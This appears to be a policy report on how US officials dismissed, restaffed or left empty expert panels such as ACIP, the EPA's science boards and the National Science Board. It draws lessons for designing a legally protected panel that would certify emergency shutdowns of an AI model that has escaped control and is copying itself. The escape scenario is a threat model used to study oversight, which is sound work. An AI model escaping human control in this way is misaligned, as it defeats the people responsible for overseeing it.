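In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), Justice Department lawyers Woodward and Zorn blamed the judge, writing that he had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." In a brief five days later, the government argued that the CDC director could not change the immunization schedule without ACIP, that ACIP had no quorum, and that nobody could reconvene it without the court's permission. It warned about what would happen if a new pathogen emerged in the meantime.

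BioWorld (2026) pointed out that Kennedy could have appointed qualified replacements, or convened the June meeting with the federal officials who sit on the committee because of their jobs. CIDRAP called the missing quorum "a choice." Matthew Zorn, arguing for the government at the appeal hearing on October 6, responded that the court might block new appointees as well.

This has some merit, since a secretary can't be sure in advance whom a judge will accept. But Murphy had objected to particular appointees and to how Kennedy chose them, so Kennedy could still appoint people with stronger qualifications through the old process. The department is now accepting nominations, which suggests it also thinks new appointments are possible. The deadline for nominations is December 31, more than nine months after the order.

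The government asked the appeals court only for the power to reconstitute the committee and did not appeal the parts of Murphy's order that suspended the January schedule and the committee's votes, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Some of the appeals judges doubted whether Murphy had properly justified blocking the appointees. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

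#### The position in December 2026

By the time of the hearing, ACIP had canceled two meetings since the March order, and a third, scheduled for October 21–23, looked likely to be canceled too. In November, IDSA Reporter, whose publisher is one of the groups suing the department, still described vaccine policy as stalled. The committee last changed its recommendations on December 5, 2025, exactly a year ago.

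Walensky's examples of the decisions that have piled up include whether to give infants an early extra dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and whether people over 75 need another RSV shot. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026) raises the same problem for vaccines that prevent cancer. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called their work a "Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace ACIP.

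The White House has acted without waiting for the committee. In May, the president signed an executive order telling the CDC and ACIP to review the January schedule. On August 10, he signed a second, giving Secretary Kennedy 90 days to present plans on the timing of childhood vaccines and other subjects. It had Kennedy work through a different body, the Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines, which he had revived a year earlier. The task force can't cast ACIP's votes on insurance coverage or on free vaccines for children, but the administration can use it to develop policy while ACIP has no members.

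### Effects on trust and vaccination

Kennedy said he was replacing the committee to restore public trust, while his critics predicted he would destroy that trust. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the dismissals on trust or vaccination rates.

The effect of the restaffing on public trust would be hard to measure, because trust in the CDC was already falling before Kennedy took office. The polls that HHS cites come from before the dismissals. In one of the surveys, people with low trust in the CDC most often said that politics influenced its recommendations and that it had issued too many conflicting ones. Kindergarten vaccination had also fallen below its pre-pandemic level, and exemptions had reached a record high. A researcher who found lower trust in 2026 would have to separate the effect of the restaffing from this older decline and from everything else Kennedy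 did.

The reasons in that survey suggest which way the effect might go, because people have more grounds for both complaints after the secretary replaced the whole committee, a judge suspended its votes, and medical societies published different advice. This is only a guess from older data. Some attitudes have remained positive. In a poll that CIDRAP reported in July 2026, 86 percent of parents who identified with Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement said the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was important to their families and communities.

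Trust among professionals may be a different matter. At the conference where Walensky spoke, someone asked how doctors should interpret changes to the CDC's web pages. Demetre Daskalakis, a physician who used to work at the CDC, advised them to check other sources before believing the pages. One remark from a known critic doesn't show how much professionals trust the agency. But people in his position advise others on whom to believe, and an AI panel would need similar people, such as security researchers and cloud engineers, to take its finding seriously.

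The effects on vaccination might be small so far because several protections remain. AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, said its members would cover everything ACIP had recommended before 2025, at no cost to patients, through the end of 2027. Richard Hughes, the lawyer for the pediatricians who sued, and a coauthor noted that a statute requires Medicare to cover flu shots and that a committee resolution from October 2024 keeps them available through the federal program for children. They also found gaps, because Medicaid's rule for adults and pharmacists' authority both depend on a current recommendation. Most of these protections exist only because others could rely on ACIP's decades of earlier decisions.

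### What would be different for an AI panel

When Judge Murphy suspended the new committee's votes, the country went back to a schedule that earlier members had approved. A new AI panel would have no earlier decisions to go back to. If a judge threw out its finding that there was no emergency, no finding would be in place, and the government might then have no power to act.

Kennedy wanted to change the vaccine schedule and needed ACIP to do it, so the lack of a quorum has hurt him as well as his opponents. In the case of the escaped model, however, a secretary who opposed a shutdown could be content with a panel that can't meet, since it would fully achieve the secretary's aim without the need to find a single sympathetic expert.

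Court delays would matter more for an AI panel than for ACIP. ACIP's members can correct a mistake at a later meeting, but an AI panel may have time for only one vote if a model is copying itself. Kennedy's new committee met 16 days after he dismissed the old one, and the court didn't suspend it until 280 days after the dismissals. Part of that delay came from the plaintiffs, who didn't challenge the new membership until November 5, but the court still took another 131 days. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, a provisional order against an AI company would last at most 45 days. If a panel had to confirm the order within that time, a secretary could replace the members and get the preferred answer long before a court working at this pace stepped in.

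People might also be slower to notice vacancies on an AI panel. ACIP normally meets three times a year in public, so doctors and reporters could see when it canceled meetings. An AI panel that met only in emergencies would have no meetings to cancel in quiet years, and its seats could stay empty for a long time before anyone outside the government needed it to vote. If the panel had to meet on a fixed schedule, even with nothing to certify, people could at least see when it failed to meet.

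An AI panel's decision would also be harder to judge afterward. Critics of the hepatitis B vote could point to the earlier recommendation and to dozens of published studies. The first AI panel to face an escaped model would probably have no comparable earlier finding, and the company or the government might hold most of the evidence. If a restaffed panel voted 5–4 that there was no emergency, outsiders would have little to check the decision against.

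## Repeated clean sweeps of the EPA's science boards and other federal panels

Administrations of both parties had restaffed boards at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before Kennedy restaffed ACIP. Between 2017 and 2026, the agency's leaders remade its two main science boards three times, once gradually and twice by dismissing all the members in a single day.

The larger of the two, the Science Advisory Board, usually has 40 to 50 members and advises on technical questions across the agency's work. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) has seven members and advises on national limits for six common air pollutants, including ozone and soot. CASAC's role is similar to certifying emergencies, though neither board does that. Its members judge whether a pollutant endangers health at current limits, an official decides what to do, and judges later give weight to whether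 the official followed the advice.

### How Trump's first EPA changed both boards

On October 31, 2017, Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred people with current EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, saying members should be financially independent of the agency. According to EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), members of three committees had received more than $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving. The rule exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received grants, and the announcement did not bar employees of companies the EPA regulates.

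The rule on agency grants addressed a reasonable concern about advisers who depend on an agency for money, but it also changed which kinds of experts could serve, because university researchers are especially likely to hold such grants. From 2017 to 2018, the share of Science Advisory Board members from universities fell from 79 to 50 percent, while industry's share rose from 6 to 23 percent. Reilly (2021), in *Decks cleared*, took these figures from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the rule. The rule was probably not the only cause of the shift, because Pruitt also ended the custom of giving members a second three-year term.

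CASAC's membership changed even more. Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, named five new members on October 10, 2018, and by the end of that year the agency had replaced all seven, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

Wheeler also abolished a panel of about two dozen experts, most of them university researchers, who had been helping CASAC review the evidence on particle pollution. E&E News' *EPA scraps science panel* reported that he dropped plans for a similar panel on ozone at the same time. E&E News' *Wheeler hands ‘YUGE win’ to foes of science panels* reported the agency's defense that neither the Clean Air Act nor CASAC's charter mentions such panels. That was true, though CASAC had relied on them for decades. By December, two of the members Wheeler had just appointed were objecting, and one, Tim Lewis of the Army Corps of Engineers, wrote that the agency should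 keep the panel to make the review more thorough (Reilly, 2018). In 2019 the agency instead named a pool of outside experts to support CASAC, and the dismissed panelists later produced their own report.

An AI panel could lose its expertise the same way. Its nine members could not examine an escaped model without engineers, and if the statute mentioned only the members, an official could remove the engineers without dismissing any members.

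The remade Science Advisory Board was less compliant than its critics expected, and wrote a series of critical reviews of the administration's plans to loosen regulations. *‘Do what y’all need to do’* (Reilly, 2025) reports that Wheeler then took away ordinary members' say in which proposed rules the board would examine. An official who misjudges the new members may therefore still be able to control what they review.

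### The resets of 2021 and 2025

Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed all 49 members of the two boards on March 31, 2021. Some had years left in their terms. He encouraged them to reapply. An agency official told Reilly that career staff would vet the candidates, although Regan would make the final choice.

Trump's appointees dismissed everyone again on January 28, 2025, the day before the Senate confirmed Lee Zeldin as the new administrator. About 100 pages of internal emails obtained by Reilly show that a group of appointees had a briefing on the boards' work on January 27 and were drafting the dismissal notice the next day. The career official who ran the boards' staff office learned of the decision late that afternoon, when he had to send out the notices. The unredacted text contains no discussion of why the members should go, but the agency redacted what appear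 to be drafts of the notice, which could have included the reasons.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ten weeks after Biden took office | Eight days after Trump took office |
| Stated aim | Reverse "deficiencies" from the previous administration | Reverse the "politicization" of the boards under Biden |
| Specific faults named | The ban on grant holders, the abolished review panels, and irregular appointments | None |
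| Who had proposed it | Environmental Protection Network, made up mostly of former EPA employees | Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration |
| Next CASAC | Named later in 2021 | Named on March 9, 2026 |
| Who came back | Two Trump appointees whom Regan had dismissed | The chair and one other member from Trump's first term |

The faults named in 2021 had some outside support. EPA (2021) cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that the EPA had not followed its standard process for appointing members. A court had also struck down the rule on grants. Neither settles whether dismissing everyone was justified.

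The EPA's public statement in 2025, under a Republican administration, reused a sentence almost word for word from Regan's 2021 announcement under a Democratic one. In both versions, the decision to "reset" the two boards "emphasizes the importance" of their role in the agency's mission. The agency promised in 2021 that the reset would reverse deficiencies. In the 2025 version, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?*, it promised to reverse politicization instead.

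That is good evidence that the first reset made the second easier to explain, but it doesn't prove that Trump's appointees would have left the boards alone if Regan had done so. They had already remade CASAC once without such a precedent, and Project 2025 had called for them to remake it again.

Politicians in both parties have objected when the other party did this. In 2017, House Democrats protested when the EPA declined to renew nine members of another science committee. Two House Republicans cited that protest in the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Michael Regan on Science Advisory Boards* (2021). They called Regan's dismissals an apparent "political purge" and complained that he had not let members finish their terms. In 2025, Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse accused the EPA of rigging the system for polluters.

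H. Christopher Frey, who ran the EPA's research office under Biden, told Inside Climate News that the two cases were entirely different. He called the 2025 dismissals a "flat-out purge" that set more of a precedent for the same thing "to happen every time." He may be right, but the difference is hard to turn into a rule. Both administrations said they were repairing earlier political interference, so both could have used a statute that allowed an official to dismiss a whole panel for that reason.

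### How the advice on soot changed

CASAC has advised, under two different memberships, on whether to tighten the annual limit on fine particles. These particles come from burning fuel and from wildfires, and are small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

Tony Cox, a consultant who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups, led the committee that Pruitt and Wheeler chose. It recommended keeping the particulate matter limit unchanged, disregarding the conclusions of the EPA's career staff. The agency followed that advice in December 2020 in its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020). According to Connecticut Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees* (2025), the committee that Regan chose recommended a tighter limit. In March 2024 the agency lowered the limit from 12 to 9 micrograms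 per cubic meter.

New studies appeared between the two reviews, so the change in membership may not explain all of the change in advice. But the career staff had already disagreed with Cox's committee during the first review, which suggests that other qualified people could have reached the opposite conclusion at the time. Overall, there is fairly strong evidence that the choice of members affected the advice.

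The tighter limit has outlasted the committee that recommended it. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in June 2026 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). In August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, complaining that the agency had not reviewed the science thoroughly (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

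An AI emergency finding would probably be less durable than an air pollution limit, which stays in force until the agency goes through a long process to change it. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would need a new finding every 90 days. If a panel had to approve each renewal, an official who lost the first vote could replace the members and win the second vote three months later.

### Three reviews without a committee

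The 2025 dismissals interrupted reviews of the limits on lead, nitrogen oxides and ozone. Mary Rice, a Harvard pulmonologist who lost her seat on CASAC, told NPR that the committee had been starting work on ozone recommendations.

The agency did not ask for nominations until May 1, 2025, and gave candidates 30 days to apply (EPA 2025). Zeldin named the new members in March 2026, after CASAC had been empty for 405 days. All three reviews were still open then.

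The emails contain no evidence that anyone wanted the delay. But the existing limit stays in place while a review waits, which benefits anyone who doesn't want to tighten it. Delay would also favor inaction with a certifying panel. An official who wanted no finding could dismiss the members on the first day of an administration, then spend a year choosing new ones through a careful, defensible process.

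### Why the seats reserved by law did not help

Congress requires both EPA boards to exist, so an administrator cannot abolish them. It also set requirements for CASAC's membership, including that one of the seven members be a physician. For the past 50 years, lung and heart specialists and other doctors who had studied air pollution held that seat, according to Joselow (2026) in The New York Times. In March 2026 Zeldin gave it to Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist and political commentator.

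Joondeph is a physician, so the appointment seems to satisfy that requirement. To ensure relevant knowledge, the statute would have had to require it, for example by reserving the seat for a physician who has published research on air pollution. An AI statute that reserved a seat for "a computer scientist" would have the same gap, since most computer scientists have never tested whether a model can evade control.

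Reserved seats also limit only who can be the next physician on the committee, and the administrator can still remove the current one. Fixed terms did not help either, because without for-cause protection a term sets only the latest date on which a member will leave. EPA (2020) announced second three-year terms for Cox and another member, James Boylan, starting that October, and Regan ended both after six months. He then reappointed Boylan, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. Members appointed in September 2024 lasted about four months.

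The other six members Zeldin named include Cox, again as chair, two employees of industrial companies and two state regulators. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) presents the state regulators as a stronger voice for the states, which help enforce the limits. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) pointed out that none of the seven is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee and many were nominated. All seven terms run from 2026 through 2028, so the present administration could fill every seat again before it leaves office in January 2029.

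The new Science Advisory Board is quite different, with 21 of its 37 members from academia and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The academic share, about 57 percent, is higher than in 2018 but still well below the 2017 level. The same administrator made both sets of appointments within six weeks.

One possible explanation is that CASAC's advice matters more in court. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law firm's commentary, cites its author's earlier claim that agreement with CASAC is both necessary and sufficient for an air rule to survive a legal challenge. That is surely too strong, but if judges give CASAC's view anything like this weight, an administrator has much more to gain from controlling it than the larger board. Two boards are too few to test this explanation,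 but it fits the expectation that officials will work hardest to control the panels whose findings have the most legal effect.

### The National Science Board had staggered terms

On April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research. The board had more formal protection than CASAC, because Congress created it in 1950 and only Congress can dissolve it. It also sets policy for the foundation and approves large expenditures. Its members serve six-year terms, and the president chooses eight of them every two years, according to Mervis (2026) in *Trump Fires All 24 Members of National Science Foundation’s Governing Body*. The 24 in the headline is the board's full size.

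Staggered terms like these offer less protection than they seem to, even if nobody breaks with custom. A four-year presidency normally includes two rounds of appointments, which fill 16 of the 24 seats, a comfortable majority. Staggering only delays that majority, and it could not do even that once the White House decided to dismiss members midterm.

The email firing the members gave no reason. The White House later told reporters that a 2021 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Arthrex*, had raised doubts about whether people not confirmed by the Senate can use the powers Congress gave the board. Jeff Powell, a Duke law professor, told NPR that he saw "a puzzling disconnect" between this reason and the firings, since removing the members would not fix any constitutional problem (Michigan Public, *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack*, 2026). He seems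 right, but the constitutional objection still matters for an AI panel because someone could raise it against any panel whose members have binding powers without Senate confirmation.

The board had a meeting scheduled for May 5, and members said it was about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China. Some of the newly fired members speculated that the White House wanted to stop them from lobbying Congress over the foundation's budget, or to make room for advisers to a new director.

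According to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, several members said the White House budget office had earlier told the foundation's leaders not to share spending details with the board, even though approving the budget was one of its legal duties. If that is accurate, the board had lost much of its power before its members were fired. Officials could weaken an AI panel in the same way by withholding the test results it needs.

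Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, defended the dismissals by arguing that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the government's priorities. This is a decent argument for ordinary advisers. Voters chose the president, and a president who must keep a predecessor's advisers for years may just ignore them. The argument is weaker for a certifying panel, whose purpose is partly to limit the government's own use of emergency powers.

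By July, the Union of Concerned Scientists had seen no sign of a new board.

### Panels that the government closed or left idle

Most panels that lost their members in 2025 did not get new ones. In February of that year, Trump ordered agencies to cut back their advisory committees. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis republished in *Scientific American*, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 committees, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. Since 1997, the first year with public data, the department had closed more than ten in a year only once before. NASA closed six of its 11 committees, and the National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52.

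The White House called the closed committees redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. Some probably were, and Carrie Wolinetz, a former National Institutes of Health official who criticizes the cuts, agrees that some committees outlive their purpose and that the government should review them regularly. But one closed committee, on long COVID, had never met, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), so there was no work to judge it by.

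Officials can get much the same result as closing a panel by leaving its seats empty or blocking its meetings. The EPA's advisory committee on children's health last met in August 2025. Its members reached their term limits in February 2026, and the agency missed its own March 1 target for filling the seats. They were still empty in July, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The group also reported that officials had blocked four meetings of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which had not met since March 2025. The task force, whose findings on disease screening affect what insurers must cover, had members available and evidence to review.

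The *Nature* analysis also found that the public had fewer chances to watch the remaining committees. The health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade. Outsiders can't easily tell when a panel that meets in private has stopped looking at a subject.

### Choosing a new panel instead

The Energy Department created its Climate Working Group without dismissing anyone. When Chris Wright picked the group's five members in 2025, his department already had advisory panels that met in public, including one on biological and environmental research. He set up the new group separately, did not announce it, and kept its discussions private. All five members had challenged mainstream climate science. According to the *Nature* analysis, the department's own reviewers called parts of the group's report "misleading" and "factually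 incorrect" before it was published, but the public learned this only because a lawsuit forced the release of internal emails.

That August, the department closed six of its panels, including the one on biological and environmental research, and merged their work into a single committee. Its chair, the Stanford physicist Persis Drell, said she understood researchers' concerns and wanted to preserve strong basic science. The committee did not meet until March 2026.

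For an official, creating a new panel has some advantages over restaffing an old one. A new panel has no angry former members to talk to reporters, and no existing charter or earlier advice to work around. The official can also choose both its question and its members. Wright's group could supply the EPA with a scientific argument for repealing the endangerment finding because the law did not require that argument to come from any particular panel. If an AI statute allowed the government to act on the findings of "qualified experts," an official could leave the certifying panel untouched and get findings from a different group.

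## Writing the rules on appointment, dismissal and voting

A statute can stop an official from seeking out friendlier experts by naming the one panel whose finding counts. It must then set rules for who appoints the panel's members, who can dismiss them and how many votes a finding requires. The dismissal rule matters most, because an official who can fire members at will can get around most of the other rules within days. Congress also has the least freedom over this rule, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it very hard to protect officials from dismissal if their decisions bind private companies.

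### When an expert becomes an "officer"

The Constitution has rules for "officers of the United States," and courts use the same category when they decide who can dismiss an official. An officer is someone who exercises significant authority under federal law. People who only give advice usually aren't officers, but a panel's members can become officers even if their work stays the same.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteers who grade cancer screenings and other preventive care. Until 2010 the grades were only advice, and the members "were not officers at all." Then the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover anything with an A or B grade at no cost to patients. The members still weighed the same kind of evidence, but by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides agreed that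 they were officers. Members of an AI panel would probably become officers too if their finding could force a company to shut down a model.

Early in the case, the government argued against this, claiming that the task force's members were just employees and that Congress had made their grades binding in the way a regulation can adopt a private organization's standards. The government dropped the argument on appeal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision*, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. A drafter could revive it, but it would be a shaky basis for an emergency law.

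Officers are either principal or inferior. The president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers work under the direction of someone the Senate has confirmed, and Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint them without Senate confirmation. The Court classed the task force's members as inferior officers because the health secretary can fire them at will and can block their recommendations from taking effect.

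The Court explained how a secretary could use the power to fire members. At least a year must pass before a recommendation graded A or B binds insurers. In that time the secretary can ask the members to withdraw it, replace those who refuse, and ask the new members to rescind it. So the Court treated the possibility of restaffing as part of what made the arrangement constitutional.

Congress had described the task force as "independent" and, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure." The Court held that these words did not protect members from dismissal, and that "independent" was best read as free from undue influence by the universities, hospitals and professional associations they belong to. If Congress wants to limit dismissals, it must use very clear and explicit language. An AI statute that merely called its panel independent would not protect the members from dismissal.

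### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

Until recently, a drafter could have copied the explicit protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The president could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." President Trump fired two of them in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

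In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president and be subject to dismissal at will. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules or deciding cases.

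If a panel could order a cloud company to switch off its machines and its members answered directly to the president, a court would almost certainly strike down any rule protecting them from dismissal without cause.

On the same day it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That tradition goes back to the first national banks. A panel created in 2027 would have nothing similar, but the case is still useful to a drafter. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) explains that the administration lost because it had not let the governor argue her case. A for-cause clause should therefore spell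 out a right to notice and a hearing, so that an official cannot announce a cause and fire someone immediately.

A more promising gap concerns inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices did not decide whether Congress can still restrict the dismissal of these officers. Before the ruling, the Court had recognized an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Members of a certifying panel would have limited duties, since they would answer a single question. However, the government could reasonably reply that deciding how much risk the public should tolerate is policymaking.

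Congress could strengthen the legal case for protecting panel members from dismissal by letting the secretary review their findings. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling in which it had treated patent judges as inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions, even though superiors could dismiss them only for cause. Under the same model, an AI panel's finding might take effect after 48 hours unless the secretary overruled it in writing, and the secretary could not fire members for making it.

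This design would protect better against manufactured findings than against suppressed ones. The Court said in *Braidwood* that a superior need not be able to force inferior officers to act, so the secretary could have the power to veto an emergency finding without the power to make the panel issue one. A secretary could still suppress a finding, but would have to sign the decision, which is harder to pass off as an honest disagreement among experts than a 4–5 vote by new members.

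This might not survive a lawsuit. The Court never made clear how the power to dismiss and the power to review together determine an officer's rank, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The patent ruling also came before *Slaughter*, which three dissenting justices warned would cause "chaos" in the lower courts.

#### Planning for the protection to fail

If a court struck down the protection against dismissal, the rest of the law would probably remain in force. The Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter* that it had removed only the invalid clause in earlier cases. A panel with a shutdown power could then keep that power after its members lost their protection, which is about the worst outcome for anyone worried about manufactured findings. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that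 presidents would control them.

A drafter can answer that question in advance with a fallback clause. The clause could say that if the members lose their protection from dismissal, their finding becomes advisory and the government needs a judge's approval for a shutdown. It should not abolish the power to order shutdowns, because an administration that opposed them could then end that power by firing one member and winning the resulting lawsuit.

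### Whether advisers are any safer

Giving the panel binding force generally makes it hard to protect its members from presidential control. A purely advisory panel is easier to ignore, though its members should be easier to protect. That protection is less certain, because advisers have lost their cases too.

In February 2021, President Biden fired Roger Severino from the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, 18 days into his three-year term. The conference studies how agencies could work better and has no power except persuasion. In *Severino v. Biden*, Millett and Walker (2023), two of the three appeals judges, agreed that Biden was free to fire him, because the law creating the council did not limit dismissals. The court explained that a fixed term is "a ceiling, not a floor," an interpretation that goes back to an 1897 Supreme Court case.

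The same court took a similar view of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs and advises the president and Congress. Trump fired two of its members in 2025. A trial judge ordered the government to restore them, holding that the law implicitly protected them from being fired during their terms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Three appeals judges put that order on hold in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They found that courts infer such protection only for bodies that decide cases, which the board does not do.

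The members argued that their removal would leave the board without a quorum, but did not persuade the appeals judges. The Record reported that the dismissals and a planned departure left the board with one member out of five, unable to open or close a project. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to rule for the fired members. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that the same court was also weighing dismissals at two obscure boards that month in light of *Slaughter*.

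These cases show that advisers have no automatic protection. They don't settle whether Congress could explicitly protect advisers, because neither statute included such a protection.

Whether explicit protection from dismissal survives may depend on who receives the panel's advice. In Severino's case, the court called advising the president and his subordinates a "purely executive" function, which suggests a president could object to protected advisers inside the executive branch. But in *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an older case in which it had treated investigating and informing as help for Congress's own work. A panel that reports to Congress on AI emergencies therefore has the best chance of keeping explicit protection.

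Officials can ignore such a panel, as the CDC director did when she overrode ACIP in 2021, but Congress can make ignoring it awkward. Congress could require the Secretary of Commerce to publish a reasoned reply within a week of any finding, or require a congressional committee to hold a hearing. These duties probably wouldn't make the panel's members officers, because neither would force a company to do anything.

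### Who should choose the members

The same distinction between officers and advisers limits who can appoint the panel. Only the president, a court or a department head can appoint inferior officers, and principal officers need Senate confirmation. If the panel's finding is binding, a scientific academy can suggest members but can't appoint them. Congress has many more options for how advisers are appointed.

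#### One official or several

Letting one official choose the members is quick, and voters know whom to blame. But that official can then shape the whole panel, as Kennedy did with ACIP.

Dividing the seats among the secretaries of commerce, energy and homeland security would bring in more kinds of expertise but add little independence, because the president can fire all three. For the panel to be much more independent, people outside the administration would have to choose some of its members. Congressional leaders from both parties already do this for many advisory commissions. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976 that they can't appoint federal officers, and it struck down the way Congress had set up the Federal Election Commission.

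Senate confirmation makes it harder for a president to get a manufactured finding, because the Senate must accept the nominees and the process can take months. It does little to stop a president from suppressing a finding, which only requires firing the current members and being slow to nominate others. The privacy board lost its quorum even though its members were Senate-confirmed.

#### Scientific academies

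A scientific academy can limit the choice of panel members to qualified people by nominating the candidates. The National Academy of Sciences nominates candidates for the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which assesses the government's plans for storing nuclear waste, and the president must choose from them. The academy's existing members elect new ones, so a president can't pack it.

This helps more when the list is short. An official given two names per seat has little room to choose, while one given ten can probably find someone with the leanings they want. For officers, though, a very short list might prompt an objection that Congress was taking over the president's power to appoint.

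The academies have weaknesses of their own. They do a lot of work under federal contracts, which gives an administration some leverage over them. Their members tend to be senior scientists, who may have little experience testing the newest AI models. An AI statute could reduce both problems by having two or three scientific bodies nominate candidates for different seats.

#### The Comptroller General and the limit in *Bowsher*

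Congress could also give the job to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office. The Comptroller General already appoints the 17 members of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress on what Medicare should pay. The president can't fire the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term, longer than three presidential terms.

The Comptroller General is independent of the president but depends on Congress, which can remove him or her by joint resolution. That was the problem in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned a law that had the Comptroller General calculate budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give the power to execute laws to someone it can remove by means other than impeachment. In *Braidwood*, the Court repeated its reasoning that an officer must "fear" and "obey"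 whoever can remove him.

The Comptroller General can therefore choose a panel that advises Congress about AI emergencies, but can't personally certify an emergency if the certificate would force the president to act. Letting the Comptroller General choose the members of a binding panel would also conflict with the rules on who can appoint officers. Nor can Congress protect a binding panel's members by requiring the Senate to approve each dismissal, because the Supreme Court rejected that arrangement in a 1926 case about a postmaster.

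The Comptroller General may well be the best single appointer for an advisory panel. But the president nominates each new Comptroller General, and one bad choice could affect the panel for 15 years. Combining the Comptroller General's appointments with nominations from academies would lower that risk.

### Size and qualifications

The statute should set an exact number of seats, because "up to twelve members" would let an official legally add supporters or leave critics' seats empty.

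The law should also say how to count votes when some seats are empty. Suppose a twelve-member panel needs eight votes and seven members support a finding. If the law always requires eight votes, removing opponents doesn't help an official who wants the finding until their replacements arrive. If it requires two-thirds of sitting members, the official only needs two opponents to leave, because seven is more than two-thirds of ten. The fixed number protects better against manufactured findings, but it makes every empty seat count as a vote against certification.

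Qualifications need to describe relevant work, not just a profession. Otherwise, an AI panel could include people whose profession qualifies them but whose work has little to do with AI, much as the EPA's clean air committee included an ophthalmologist. The task force's statute is even looser, requiring only "appropriate expertise." An AI statute could require some members to have tested whether advanced models can evade human control.

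That would leave a small pool of candidates, many of them with ties to AI companies. Strict rules on both expertise and independence might make some seats impossible to fill, and an official could use the shortage as an excuse to leave seats empty. It seems better to reserve perhaps half the seats for this kind of specialist, and to let people qualify two years after leaving an AI company. New eligibility rules should apply only to future appointments. Otherwise an official could use a new rule to push out sitting members, much as Pruitt's ban on grant holders changed the EPA's boards.

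### How long a takeover takes with staggered terms

Suppose the panel has twelve members with six-year terms, and two seats open every March. A new secretary, who takes office in January and has sole power to fill the seats, wants to control the panel's findings. Assume that:

- the secretary can't dismiss anyone, and nobody leaves early
- all twelve existing members would vote against the secretary
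- every new member votes as the secretary wishes

The secretary gains two seats in each annual round, or six after three rounds. The seventh seat, which gives a majority, comes in the fourth round, a little over three years after the secretary takes office. With at-will removal, gaining a majority would take days, as it did at ACIP.

The time also depends on how many votes certification requires. If it requires *v* votes out of twelve, the secretary needs *v* seats to manufacture a finding and 13 − *v* seats to block one.

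| Votes needed to certify | Seats needed to manufacture a finding | Round in which the secretary gets them | Seats needed to block a finding | Round in which the secretary gets them | Round for blocking if the secretary fills only one seat a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
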